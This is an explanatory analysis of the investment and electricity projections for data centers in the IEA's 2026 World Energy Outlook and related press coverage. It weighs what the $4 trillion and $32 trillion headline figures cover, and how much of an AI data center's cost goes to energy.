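# The investment figures behind the IEA's 2026 data center outlook

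## What did the IEA publish in November 2026, and what does it count as investment?

The World Energy Outlook is the main yearly report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that gathers energy data and advises governments on energy policy. The agency's 32 member countries include the United States, Japan and most of the European Union. The 2026 edition, published on 19 November, projects that the world's data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI models and much of the internet, will use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as they do now. Technology journalists linked this projection to about $4 trillion of spending on AI data centers and to $32 trillion of infrastructure. Interpreting either figure requires knowing what the IEA projected, on which assumptions, and what it counts as investment.

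### The scenarios

The numbers in the outlook are conditional projections, though news stories tend to quote them as forecasts. The IEA assumes a set of government policies, works out how energy supply and demand would develop under them, and calls the result a scenario. Different assumptions give different numbers, so the outlook always contains several scenarios.

Evans (2026) describes the IEA's main scenarios in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already put into law or into force, which amounts to assuming that they drop all their other plans. The Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) adds policies that governments have worked out firmly but not yet brought into force, and excludes bare pledges. For its net-zero scenario, the IEA starts from a limit of 1.5C of global warming in 2100 and works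 backwards to what would have to happen to meet it.

The 2026 edition also has a new case exploring an additional response to the Hormuz crisis, the disruption of oil and gas exports through the Strait of Hormuz after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026. According to Evans, the response could bring a steeper decline for oil and gas, though the main scenarios changed little from the year before. According to the full title of the IEA's launch announcement, *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the scale of the change depends on how long the shock lasts.

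The policy assumptions probably determine less of the outcome for data centers than for coal or electric cars. The number of data centers built depends heavily on companies and their lenders. The IEA wrote in April 2026 that the spending had outgrown what technology companies can pay from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building now depends on investor sentiment in capital markets. The amount of electricity each data center uses is also uncertain. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. A figure for 2030 "under STEPS" therefore depends on assumptions about chips, financing and how people use AI, as well as about laws.

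### How much electricity

Under STEPS, data centers could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, an article for the Irish technology site TechCentral, Kitson (2026) gives the same figure and calls it double the current level.

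The starting point comes from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a special report in the outlook series published in April 2026. The report put data centers' consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. The November figure of "roughly 1,000" TWh is about 5% higher. That could be a small upward revision or just 950 rounded up, so the difference is not good evidence that the projection changed.

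Doubling data centers' electricity use in five years would mean slightly slower growth than in 2025. Use grew by 17% that year, whereas going from 485 to 1,000 TWh by 2030 takes about 15.6% a year, and reaching 950 TWh takes about 14.4%. In April, the IEA explained that shortages throughout the supply chain, from grid connections to memory chips, had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It saw more room for growth to exceed expectations after 2030.

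Electricity use is growing faster at AI-focused data centers than at data centers overall. It rose by 50% at AI-focused centers in 2025, and the IEA projected in April that it would triple there by 2030, while use at all data centers would double. Some press coverage confuses the two projections. Morales (2026), in the Tom's Hardware story *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, applies the doubling for all data centers to AI data centers.

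Kitson reports a 70% increase in data centers' CO₂ emissions by 2030. Since their electricity use is expected to double, this implies about 15% less CO₂ per unit of electricity than today. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of data centers' electricity in the United States by 2030, coal to supply nearly half for AI data centers in China, and renewables to supply around 70% in the European Union. It also warned of strain on existing grids and equipment supply chains, and called for more grid investment.

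### Gigawatts, AI factories and Great Britain

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity, while a gigawatt (GW) is the rate at which a power plant supplies electricity or a data center draws it. One GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that draws 1 GW constantly for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh, so 1,000 TWh a year is a constant draw of about 114 GW.

Press coverage of the outlook mixed the two units. Morales reported 93 large "AI factories", the IEA's term for cutting-edge data centers designed specifically for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. The agency tracks these sites by satellite and found in April that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. The projected 50 GW would average a little over half a gigawatt per site, or roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

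The 50 GW is best read as an upper limit on what these 93 sites could draw once complete, and it is a poor guide to what they will draw in any particular year. If all of them ran at full capacity all year, they would use 438 TWh, most of the growth the IEA projects for all data centers between 2025 and 2030. They will use less because, as the IEA explained in April, operators fill a data center with servers gradually and often begin with a larger grid connection than they need, and some projects are never built.

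In Morales's headline, data centers add the equivalent of an entire Great Britain to the strain on energy supplies. Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, makes much the same comparison, with another Great Britain joining the grid. A country's electricity use can be measured by yearly consumption or peak demand, and it is unclear from either headline which is meant.

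The comparison most likely sets the capacity of the 93 sites against Great Britain's peak demand, though this is an inference from the size of the numbers. Great Britain uses very roughly 300 TWh of electricity a year, and its demand climbs to somewhat under 50 GW on a cold winter evening. The 50 GW of AI factories closely matches that peak, while the projected growth in data centers' consumption, around 500 TWh, is more than one and a half times Great Britain's annual use. The distinction matters because British demand falls every night and every summer, while data centers run around the clock. Over a year, 50 GW of them working near capacity would use far more electricity than Great Britain does.

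### What counts as investment

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers, chips or power plants. It excludes running costs such as wages and electricity bills. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets, now spend heavily on these assets. The IEA put the combined capex of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion.

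The IEA compiles energy investment figures every year for the whole world, by type of asset instead of by company. It published the latest edition, *World Energy Investment 2026*, in May 2026. The agency defines investment as capital spending on assets. In fossil fuels and power, it counts spending that raises or replaces energy supply, and in efficiency, it counts spending that reduces energy demand. Electricity investment covers power plants, battery storage and grids, whether new or replacements.

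The IEA's investment figures exclude operation and maintenance, research, financing costs, and mergers and acquisitions. The price Google paid for Intersect Power, a company that operates solar and battery projects, does not count because the deal transferred existing assets from one owner to another. If Google now pays Intersect to build a new solar farm, the construction cost counts. A long-term contract to buy electricity does not count, whatever its value, because it is a running cost for the buyer.

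The IEA spreads the cost of a power plant evenly from the year of the final investment decision, when the project secures its financing or starts construction, to the year the plant begins operating. A $1 billion plant with a final investment decision in 2027 that starts operating in 2030 is counted as $250 million in each of those four years. Much of the spending on the gas turbines that data center developers ordered in 2025 will therefore be counted in later years.

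The energy investment total almost certainly excludes chips, servers and data center buildings. The methodology does not list them among its exclusions, so this is an inference, but a server does not supply energy and nobody buys one to reduce energy demand. The IEA's breakdown of data center spending in the same publication is stronger evidence. The IEA estimates that investment in IT and other data center equipment, together with energy for data centers, came to $565 billion in 2025. It assigns $105 billion of this to the energy sector, for grid upgrades, power equipment and generation, which leaves $460 billion, more than four-fifths of the total, outside it. That split would make little sense if the IEA also counted chips as energy investment.

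The boundary is slightly unclear in places. The IEA counts the extra cost of equipment that is more efficient than the local market average, so a small part of what a developer spends on unusually efficient cooling might be included. The $105 billion includes uninterruptible power supplies and back-up units, which sit inside the data center and do not obviously belong with power plants, storage or grids. The phrase "IT and other data centre equipment" leaves it unclear whether the $565 billion covers the shell of the building. None of these ambiguities is large enough to change how the chips are classified.

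The measures differ in size as much as in scope, as the IEA's April figure for company capex and the IEA's May figures for everything else make plain:

| Measure | What it covers | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of five large technology companies | All their long-lived assets, in data centers or elsewhere | Over $400 billion (2025) |
| Data center investment | IT and other equipment, plus energy for data centers | $565 billion (2025) |
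| Energy investment | Energy supply, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification | $3.4 trillion (2026, expected) |
| Power-sector investment | Generation, grids and storage | $1.6 trillion (2026, expected) |
| Grid investment | Power lines, substations and transformers | $550 billion (2026, expected) |

These rows overlap, so adding them up gives a meaningless total. Grid investment is part of power-sector investment, which is part of energy investment. Hyperscalers' capex pays for a good share of data center investment. Adding data center investment to energy investment for the same year counts most or all of the $105 billion twice.

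Every figure in the table covers one year. Headline figures for infrastructure often add up several years of spending, and such a total means little unless the reader knows which years it covers. Grid spending held at the 2026 level, for example, would total $2.75 trillion over five years and $5.5 trillion over ten. The IEA also uses cumulative figures. It projects around $120 billion of investment in dispatchable power (plants that can run on demand) in Japan and Korea over the coming decade, an average of about $12 billion a year for the two countries combined.

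An investment figure can be a total or an increase over some baseline, such as last year's spending, another scenario, or an imagined world without the new data centers. Grid investment in 2026, for example, is $550 billion in total, which is nearly 20%, or about $90 billion, more than the year before. The two technology sites differ on this point. Morales's headline refers to $4 trillion in spending, while one version of the title on Udinmwen's article refers to an "extra" $4 trillion.

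By default, the IEA expresses its investment figures in 2025 dollars, using 2025 exchange rates and removing general inflation country by country. Companies report their capex in nominal dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. The difference is small over a year or two but grows over time. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, $100 billion spent in 2030 is worth about $88 billion in 2025 dollars, and the same sum spent in 2050 is worth about $54 billion.

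The amount of equipment a dollar buys changes even after adjusting for inflation. The IEA attributes part of the 2026 rise in grid investment to higher prices for transformers and cables, so the length of new line has grown by less than the spending. Cheaper solar panels account for part of the fall in spending on renewables since 2024. The agency calculates that the investments expected across the energy sector in 2026 would cost nearly twice as much without the cost reductions of the past ten years.

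## What does the $4 trillion of data center spending cover?

The $4 trillion is an IEA projection of total spending on data centers worldwide through 2030. It covers both conventional and AI data centers, and almost certainly includes the chips and servers inside them. The headlines from Morales and Udinmwen omit both the years and what the money buys.

### The IEA's wording

A fuller version of the claim appeared in China on 19 November, several hours before the Tom's Hardware story. 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) is a short item from the news service Jiemian, carried by a financial portal known in English as East Money. According to the item, the IEA wrote that investors would put about $4 trillion into data centers worldwide by 2030, after investing $565 billion in 2025. Data centers dedicated to training and running AI, rather than to traditional uses such as cloud storage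 and video streaming, would account for about three-quarters of the added investment.

Zhitong Finance (2026), in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”*, gives the same two sums and describes the $4 trillion as cumulative. Both articles paraphrase an English text in Chinese. They are good evidence for the numbers but weaker evidence for the exact wording, and some of the interpretation depends on small words such as "added" and "by".

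The $4 trillion probably covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, since East Money's item describes 2025 as already past. Spending would then average $800 billion a year, 42% above the 2025 level. But neither article states a start year. If the IEA included 2025 in the total, about $3.4 trillion would remain for the following five years, or $687 billion a year. If it started from 2027, because 2026 was nearly over when the outlook came out, the average would be $1 trillion a year.

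### Total or extra?

The "extra" in TechRadar's alternative title probably means that investors will spend $4 trillion on top of the large amount they have already spent on data centers. That reading matches East Money's account.

"Extra" could also mean $4 trillion more than investors would have spent at the 2025 rate, which would be a far larger claim. Five more years at $565 billion a year come to about $2.8 trillion, so the total would have to reach about $6.8 trillion. Spending would need to grow by about 31% a year, to nearly $2.2 trillion in 2030.

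The IEA's electricity projection offers a rough way to choose between the two. In 2025, investors spent $565 billion and data centers' yearly electricity use rose by about 70 TWh, which works out at about $8 billion per additional TWh. Euronews reported a projection of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, about 515 TWh above the 2025 level. At $8 billion per TWh, that increase would cost $4.1 trillion. Reaching the 950 TWh that the IEA projected in April would cost $3.7 trillion.

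A total of $6.8 trillion would instead pay for about 850 TWh of growth, far more than the IEA projects. This calculation is rough, because companies spend money well before a data center reaches its full electricity use, and some of the money replaces old servers. But the result is so close to $4 trillion that the $6.8 trillion figure is hard to defend.

### AI data centers or all data centers?

Both Chinese articles apply the $4 trillion to data centers in general, so coverage that calls it AI spending overstates AI's share. On the simplest interpretation, AI accounts for three-quarters of the total, or $3 trillion, which leaves $1 trillion for everything else.

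The three-quarters share may not apply to the whole $4 trillion, because Zhitong Finance describes it as a share of the expected growth. If that means growth over the 2025 rate of spending, the share applies only to the $1.2 trillion by which $4 trillion exceeds five more years at $565 billion a year. AI data centers would get about $0.9 trillion of that increase, plus whatever part of the original $565 billion a year already went to them. Neither article gives AI's share of 2025 spending, so under this interpretation AI's part of the $4 trillion can't be calculated.

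A third version applies the fraction to electrical capacity. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, with more than three-quarters of it for servers optimized for AI. The article appeared on IrishDentist.ie, a general news site despite its name, and deserves less weight than the IEA's own publications would. But it raises the possibility that the fraction began as a share of gigawatts and that journalists then applied it to dollars. If so, AI's share of the money would probably be higher than three-quarters, because a gigawatt of AI servers tends to cost more than a gigawatt of ordinary ones.

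### Chips and servers

The best evidence that the $4 trillion includes computing hardware is the $565 billion beside it in East Money's item. It matches the IEA's May 2026 figure for 2025, which includes IT equipment. It would be odd for the IEA to present a projection that excludes servers as following a sum that includes them.

This is an inference, since neither article lists what the $4 trillion covers. Like the $565 billion, the $4 trillion may or may not include the shell of the building. If the IEA leaves out walls and land, the full cost of the data centers would be somewhat higher than $4 trillion. The $4 trillion very likely includes some energy spending, as the $565 billion does.

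An older IEA figure for 2025 is still in circulation. TechCrunch's *Data centers now attract more investment than than finding new oil supplies* reported that global spending on data centers would reach $580 billion that year, $40 billion more than spending on new oil supplies. The IEA made that estimate before the year ended. Its later figure of $565 billion is only about 3% lower, so the choice between them makes little difference. The $565 billion is the better base for calculating growth because it is newer and goes with the $4 trillion figure.

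The $4 trillion probably comes from STEPS, like the electricity projection, but the Chinese articles do not name a scenario. It is probably also in 2025 dollars, the IEA's usual unit. With inflation of 2.5% a year, companies spending $800 billion a year in 2025 dollars would actually pay about $4.3 trillion in total.

### How large is $4 trillion next to current spending?

Data center investment was $565 billion in 2025. To total $4 trillion over 2026 to 2030, it would have to grow by about 12% a year, reaching nearly $1 trillion in 2030. That growth rate would be slow by recent standards. In April, the IEA expected five large technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75%, or about $300 billion, in 2026.

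Those five companies' capex is a different measure from data center investment. In slides for the Asia Clean Energy Forum in June 2026, the IEA described the capex as "largely on data centres", so some of it goes elsewhere. Data center investment also includes spending by everyone else, such as smaller cloud companies and developers who build data centers and rent them out.

Still, most of a $300 billion increase in the five companies' capex would presumably go to data centers. If all of it did, and everyone else's spending stayed flat, data center investment would rise from $565 billion to about $865 billion in 2026. That would exceed the $800 billion annual average implied by the IEA's projection.

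How much growth remains after 2026 depends heavily on where 2026 itself ends up:

| Data center investment in 2026 | Yearly change after 2026 that gives $4 trillion by 2030 | Level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $632 billion (12% above 2025) | +12% | $990 billion |
| $700 billion (24% above 2025) | +7% | $910 billion |
| $800 billion (42% above 2025) | None | $800 billion |
| $865 billion (53% above 2025) | −4% | $740 billion |
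| $989 billion (75% above 2025) | −11% | $630 billion |

The IEA's capex estimate and its $4 trillion figure together suggest that yearly spending on data centers will roughly level off after 2026, or even fall. This is surprising, given that the $4 trillion figure appeared in headlines about a spending boom. Even if "about $4 trillion" were rounded down from $4.3 trillion, investment that began at $865 billion a year would only hold steady.

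There are several possible explanations. The IEA may expect shortages of grid connections, memory chips and other equipment to limit how much companies can build. Some of the five companies' extra capex may go to things other than data centers, or to higher prices. The projection may also be conservative. If an agency starts from electricity demand and works out the investment needed to serve it, its figure will not necessarily match what companies plan to spend, especially when those plans change quickly.

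The 75% rise is an estimate from April. Large technology companies revise their capex plans when they publish quarterly results, and have done so at least twice since then. The figure of over $700 billion therefore shows roughly how large spending will be in 2026, but the companies' latest guidance is a better source. A higher total for 2026 would make the IEA's projection look even more cautious, while a lower one would leave more room for growth later in the decade.

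### Other forecasts

In its middle scenario, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that AI-related data center capacity will require $5.2 trillion of capital expenditure by 2030. The estimate rises to $7.9 trillion if demand is stronger and falls to $3.7 trillion if demand is more constrained.

PwC's *data centre outlook* extends much further into the future. The accounting and consulting firm commissioned Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, to model capital expenditure on data centers in 46 countries and territories. Spending totals $31.6 trillion in the central scenario. Deccan Chronicle's *Data Center Spending to Reach $31.6 Trillion by 2050 on AI Boom* gives the end year as 2050 and adds that the total could reach $50 trillion if companies and consumers adopt AI faster.

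| Forecast | Years | Scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Probably 2026 to 2030 | All data centers worldwide | About $4 trillion |
| McKinsey, constrained demand | About five years, to 2030 | AI-related capacity only | $3.7 trillion |
| McKinsey, middle scenario | About five years, to 2030 | AI-related capacity only | $5.2 trillion |
| McKinsey, strong demand | About five years, to 2030 | AI-related capacity only | $7.9 trillion |
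| PwC, central scenario | Through 2050 | All data centers in 46 countries and territories | $31.6 trillion |
| PwC, faster AI adoption | Through 2050 | All data centers in 46 countries and territories | $50 trillion |

McKinsey's figures cover only AI-related capacity, while the IEA's $4 trillion also includes other data centers. The full $4 trillion falls within McKinsey's range, but if AI data centers account for about $3 trillion of it, the IEA's projection for them is lower than even McKinsey's constrained scenario.

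The gap may come more from cost per GW than from the amount of capacity. McKinsey's constrained scenario adds 78 GW over five years, which implies about $47 billion per GW. Three-quarters of the 120 GW that O'Sullivan reports is 90 GW, which at $3 trillion comes to about $33 billion per GW. So the IEA may expect more AI capacity than McKinsey's constrained scenario includes, at a lower cost per GW. This comparison relies on O'Sullivan's figure, and the two organizations may account for replacement servers or power equipment differently.

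McKinsey's higher scenarios depend on demand for generative AI, which requires computing power both to train models and to run them. The estimate covers "the next five years" to 2030, so it dates from around 2025, before the expected jump in capex in 2026. That jump makes the middle scenario easier to reach. If data center investment came to $865 billion in 2026, it would have to grow by only about 9% a year afterwards to total $5.2 trillion by 2030. Reaching $7.9 trillion would take growth of about 30% a year. Both calculations understate the growth needed, because they count spending on conventional data centers toward totals that cover only AI.

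PwC's total is almost eight times the IEA's, mainly because it covers about 25 years, at an average of roughly $1.3 trillion a year. Starting from the IEA's $565 billion for 2025, annual spending would need to grow by only about 6% a year for cumulative spending to reach $31.6 trillion by 2050. That is half the growth rate underlying the IEA's $4 trillion.

PwC argues that data centers differ from earlier infrastructure because operators have to renew their investment every four to six years. Railway companies spent heavily at the start and much less once the network was in place. Most data center spending goes on hardware, according to Deccan Chronicle, and hardware ages quickly. Replacement also affects the IEA's shorter period. Servers installed in 2025 would come up for renewal between 2029 and 2031, so some of the spending in 2030 will maintain existing computing capacity without adding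 any.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers mostly from their profits and cash reserves. The investments have now outgrown these sources, so the companies also need to sell bonds or shares, borrow from banks and investment funds, or have an outside developer raise the money and rent them the finished data center.

Outside financing makes the spending more fragile. A company with large profits can keep building through a bad year if its managers still believe in the project, but lenders and shareholders can change their minds within weeks. Higher interest rates or a general fall in share prices might be enough, even without proof that AI has failed.

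Market sentiment was already mixed on the day the outlook came out. East Money ran one headline about the chipmaker Nvidia far exceeding expectations for the quarter and another about why companies that make GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, had slumped across the board. A single day on the stock market is weak evidence about spending in 2030, but it is a fair illustration of the market sentiment that data center builders now depend on.

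The returns have to be large because the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete so quickly. The IEA places roughly four-fifths of the 2025 total outside the energy sector, and the middle of PwC's replacement cycle is five years. If four-fifths of the $4 trillion buys equipment that lasts five years, then by the end of 2030 the owners would have to recover about $640 billion a year just to get back what they paid for it. They would need more to cover electricity, wages, interest and profit. Some of this money can come from cloud services and advertising, but AI is the reason for most of the new spending.

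### Will the spending continue?

Growing demand is the best argument for the spending. According to the IEA, major model providers reported three times as many active users in April 2026 as a year earlier, and five times the revenue. People are also moving to uses that need more computing power, such as video generation and agents. The agency found early signs that AI is raising productivity in some sectors, which would give businesses a reason to keep paying for it.

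However, revenue growth alone does not show whether the investment pays off. Fivefold growth from a small base can still leave revenue well below the cost of the equipment. A lender needs to compare the dollars that AI brings in with the several hundred billion a year that its hardware will cost to replace.

Construction is further evidence that companies are acting on their plans. Zhitong Finance reported that the IEA's satellite tracking found a tenfold increase in data center capacity in two years. The figure must refer to the AI factories that the agency tracks, since total data center capacity could hardly have grown tenfold while data centers' electricity use rose by 17% in a year. Growth may have sped up since the IEA's April measurement, although the two measurements may not cover the same sites.

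The arguments on the other side begin with supply. According to Morales's subheading, the real bottleneck is power grids, not AI chips. But in April the IEA also reported a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Shortages reduce the number of data centers that companies can complete, but they also raise prices, so spending can keep rising while construction slows.

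Public opposition could also slow construction. The IEA found that communities were opposing data center projects amid worries about electricity prices, jobs and the environment. Deccan Chronicle described the technology industry as trying to reduce a backlash that threatened to slow the buildout. The war in the Middle East could also affect where companies build. The IEA noted that combatants had already targeted data centers in conflict zones.

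The energy needed for an AI task is falling steeply each year, partly because better software lets the same hardware do more work. If demand for AI stopped growing, improvements on that scale would soon leave a large share of the new servers idle. So far, cheaper AI seems to have led people to use much more of it. The spending plans are based on the assumption that this will continue for years, and lenders have more reason to question that assumption than any other.

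Heavy spending through 2027 looks likely. O'Sullivan estimates that a data center takes two to three years to build, so many sites begun in 2025 and 2026 will still need money in 2027 and 2028. Spending on servers is less certain than spending on buildings, because operators install servers gradually and a company short of money could finish a building and leave part of it empty. Since hardware makes up most of the cost, a loss of confidence could reduce spending well before construction stopped.

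Spending could still reach $4 trillion even if it fell moderately. If investment ran at $865 billion in both 2026 and 2027, it would need to average about $757 billion over the following three years. If spending instead halved from 2028 onwards, the five-year total would be about $3 trillion, and if it halved from 2027, about $2.6 trillion.

A fall would also affect some energy companies. In April, the IEA examined share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not lifted the energy sector as a whole, because data centers are too small a part of its business. But the valuations of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment, along with some nuclear companies and energy startups, had become more closely tied to AI. These companies are deciding how much manufacturing capacity to add based on orders from data centers, and they would have excess capacity if the orders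 stopped.

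## Where does the $32 trillion come from, and what does it measure?

The $32 trillion figure appears in the title of a TechRadar article, but its origin and scope are unconfirmed. The most likely source is PwC's forecast of $31.6 trillion of data center spending through 2050, which rounds to $32 trillion. The figure is almost certainly far too large to be spending on AI data centers through 2030.

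### The TechRadar titles

TechRadar published the article on 24 November 2026, five days after the outlook came out, and gave it at least three titles. The page's main title refers to AI's "$32 trillion data center boom", and the social media version has "infrastructure boom" instead. The Apple News version, Udinmwen's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026), gives the sum as "an extra $4 trillion in spending". The page's web address also contains $4 trillion. None of the titles specifies what the money buys or over which years it is spent.

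The $4 trillion version is probably the oldest. News sites usually create an article's address from its first headline and keep it when the headline changes, since a new address would break existing links. If TechRadar worked this way, someone replaced $4 trillion with $32 trillion. A typing error is unlikely, because the larger sum appears in two differently worded titles. The editor more likely had a second figure available.

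It is also unconfirmed whether TechRadar corrected the figure. If it had replaced $32 trillion with $4 trillion, the main title should have the smaller figure, but it has the larger one.

The titles do not clearly attribute the $32 trillion figure to the IEA. "IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids" attributes a warning about the grids to the agency. The figure is part of the description of the boom and could have come from another source, though many readers will assume that the IEA calculated it.

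Other outlets do not appear to have repeated the $32 trillion figure. Morales used $4 trillion in the Tom's Hardware headline, and East Money had already attributed that sum to the IEA on the day of the launch. If the IEA had also published a $32 trillion total for data centers, reporters writing about a spending boom would be unlikely to have chosen a sum one-eighth the size.

This is weaker evidence against a $32 trillion total for energy investment, which technology reporters would have less reason to mention. Evans covered the outlook as an energy story, but that article's list of highlights contains no investment totals, not even the $4 trillion, so the absence of $32 trillion means little. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) covers investment as well as AI and could well include a total of this size for some part of the energy system.

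### Could it be spending through 2030?

Spread over 2026 to 2030, $32 trillion would be $6.4 trillion a year. That is nearly twice the $3.4 trillion the IEA expects the world to invest in energy in 2026, and more than 11 times what investors put into data centers in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* implies capital spending of about $700 billion in 2026 for the largest technology companies combined, about one-ninth of that yearly average.

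Spending could not jump immediately to $6.4 trillion a year. Starting from $565 billion in 2025, it would have to almost double every year to total $32 trillion over 2026–2030, and would reach about $16 trillion in 2030. The world economy produces very roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so data centers would take up more than a tenth of that output.

The physical projections also rule out this reading. Spread over the 120 GW of new capacity that O'Sullivan reports, $32 trillion is $267 billion per GW, compared with $33 billion for the $4 trillion and $47 billion in McKinsey's constrained scenario. Differences in accounting could not explain so large a gap.

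A calculation based on electricity use leads to a similar conclusion. At the 2025 rate of about $8 billion per additional TWh, $32 trillion would add about 4,000 TWh a year to data centers' electricity use. That increase would be roughly an eighth of the world's expected electricity demand in 2030 and nearly eight times the data center growth the IEA projects.

### Which other totals come to $32 trillion?

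Over a longer period, $32 trillion could be the total for several kinds of investment. The table shows how fast each would have to grow or shrink every year for its total from 2026 onwards to reach $32 trillion by a given date. Each starts from its 2026 level, except data centers, which start from their 2025 level.

| Measure | Yearly level | $32 trillion by 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
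| Energy investment | $3.4 trillion | −1% | −7% | −10% |
| Power-sector investment plus end-use electrification | $2 trillion | +10% | +1% | −4% |
| Power-sector investment | $1.6 trillion | +15% | +4% | −2% |
| Grid investment | $550 billion | +36% | +17% | +6% |
| Data center investment | $565 billion | +30% | +15% | +6% |

Every row contains at least one plausible growth rate, so matching the $32 trillion figure is, by itself, weak evidence for any one reading. It also helps to ask whether an editor could reasonably have called the total in each reading an AI boom.

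The $32 trillion figure fits well with total energy investment through 2035. The $3.4 trillion expected for 2026 is 5% more than in 2025, which puts 2025 investment at about $3.2 trillion, and ten years at that level would total $32 trillion. The outlook uses ten-year periods elsewhere, and Evans reports, for example, that cooling will drive 40% of the growth in useful energy consumption over the next decade. For the total to be $32 trillion, yearly investment would have to fall slightly below its 2026 level, which could happen if companies spent less on oil and gas or if clean energy equipment kept getting cheaper.

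Describing the whole sum as AI investment would be a serious mistake, because energy investment also pays for oil wells, home insulation and much else that has nothing to do with AI. Energy spending for data centers was $105 billion in 2025, only about 3% of the world's energy investment that year.

TechRadar's main title is weak evidence that something like this happened. It opens with the quotation "No credible pathway to return to the way it was before", which would suit the energy shock caused by the Hormuz crisis better than it suits data centers. If the quotation comes from a passage about the energy system as a whole, the title already mixes the two subjects, and the $32 trillion could have ended up there the same way. This is a guess, because the title doesn't name the speaker.

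At the 2026 rate of $1.6 trillion a year, power-sector investment would take 20 years to reach $32 trillion. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026 Launch Presentation* (2026) also gives a broader total of $2 trillion a year, at which reaching $32 trillion would take 16 years. That total includes end-use electrification, which is spending on things like electric cars and heat pumps that run on electricity instead of fuel. The presentation describes the $1.6 trillion as investment in "electricity supply and infrastructure". This slightly resembles the "infrastructure boom" in one of TechRadar's titles, but journalists routinely call data centers infrastructure.

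The $32 trillion could plausibly be total power-sector investment through 2040, which would require investment to grow by about 4% a year. A total through 2050 is implausible because it would average about $1.3 trillion a year, less than the world already spends, even though electricity demand is rising. Whatever the end year, data centers would again be only one of many customers for the new power plants and lines.

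Grid investment could account for the $32 trillion only if it grows steadily until 2050. This reading also fits poorly with the titles, in which the boom strains power grids, because spending on grid expansion would relieve that strain.

### The PwC forecast

Unlike any of the energy totals, PwC's total matches TechRadar's main title in both subject and size. Like that title, Deccan Chronicle's headline about the PwC forecast links the spending to an "AI boom". PwC's total also requires the fewest mistakes of any candidate, since an editor would only have had to round the number, leave out the end year, and put it next to a warning from a different organization.

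This remains an inference, so TechRadar's figure should not be cited as PwC's, let alone the IEA's. Anyone who needs a long-term forecast can cite the PwC figure directly, with its end year.

If the PwC reading is correct, the missing year makes the headline badly misleading. If $4 trillion of PwC's total falls between 2026 and 2030, in line with the IEA's projection, the other $28 trillion or so would come over the following two decades. But the outlook's headline projections for data centers, including the doubling of their electricity use, are for 2030. A reader who connects that increase in demand with $32 trillion of construction will greatly overestimate how much companies expect to build this decade.

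Much of the $32 trillion would replace worn-out or obsolete equipment, so the world would not have $32 trillion worth of data centers in 2050. If spending grew by 6% a year from its 2025 level, the last five years would account for about $10 trillion, or a third of the total. Operators would have retired most of the servers they bought before those five years, though some older buildings and power equipment would still be in use.

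Inflation could shrink the figure further. If PwC's total is in nominal dollars, spending grows steadily, and prices rise by 2.5% a year, the total of about $32 trillion would be worth roughly $22 trillion in 2025 dollars. Comparing it with the $4 trillion would require expressing both sums in the same year's dollars.

### Can the two sums be combined?

Adding the $4 trillion and the $32 trillion does not give a meaningful total under any of the likely readings. If the $32 trillion is PwC's forecast, it already includes most or all of the spending that the IEA projects through 2030. If it is energy investment, the two figures overlap in the energy spending for data centers, by an amount that depends on which years the $32 trillion covers.

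Dividing $32 trillion by $4 trillion is just as misleading. Under the PwC reading, average yearly data center spending would rise by 75%, not eightfold. The first $4 trillion is spread over five years, or $800 billion a year, and the remaining $28 trillion over 20 years, or $1.4 trillion a year.

If the $32 trillion measures energy investment, dividing the $4 trillion by it does not show that data centers will receive an eighth of the world's energy investment. Most of the $4 trillion probably falls outside energy investment, and that sum covers about five years, while the $32 trillion would cover ten.

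A fair comparison covers the same years for both industries. If energy investment stayed at its 2026 level, it would total $17 trillion over five years, and the $4 trillion for data centers would equal a little under a quarter of that. This ratio compares how much is spent in each industry; data centers' share of energy investment is far smaller.

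## How much of the cost of an AI data center goes to energy?

Energy supply makes up about a tenth of the cost of an AI data center if it includes only a new gas plant, its pipeline and a grid connection. The share rises to about a quarter with the transformers, backup generators and batteries inside the data center's fence. The chips, servers and networking cost almost five times as much as the gas plant, pipeline and grid connection combined.

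### Rated capacity and average draw

A data center's rated capacity is the most power it can draw at once. Its average draw is lower, partly because operators keep some capacity in reserve. The IEA cites the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, which found that hyperscale sites drew an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year. Smaller sites that rent space to several customers averaged 57%. At 75%, a site rated at 1 GW uses about 6.6 TWh a year.

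Cost estimates per gigawatt also differ in whether they use IT power or facility power. IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The research group Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for other companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per GW of IT power, or typically about $30 billion per GW of facility power.

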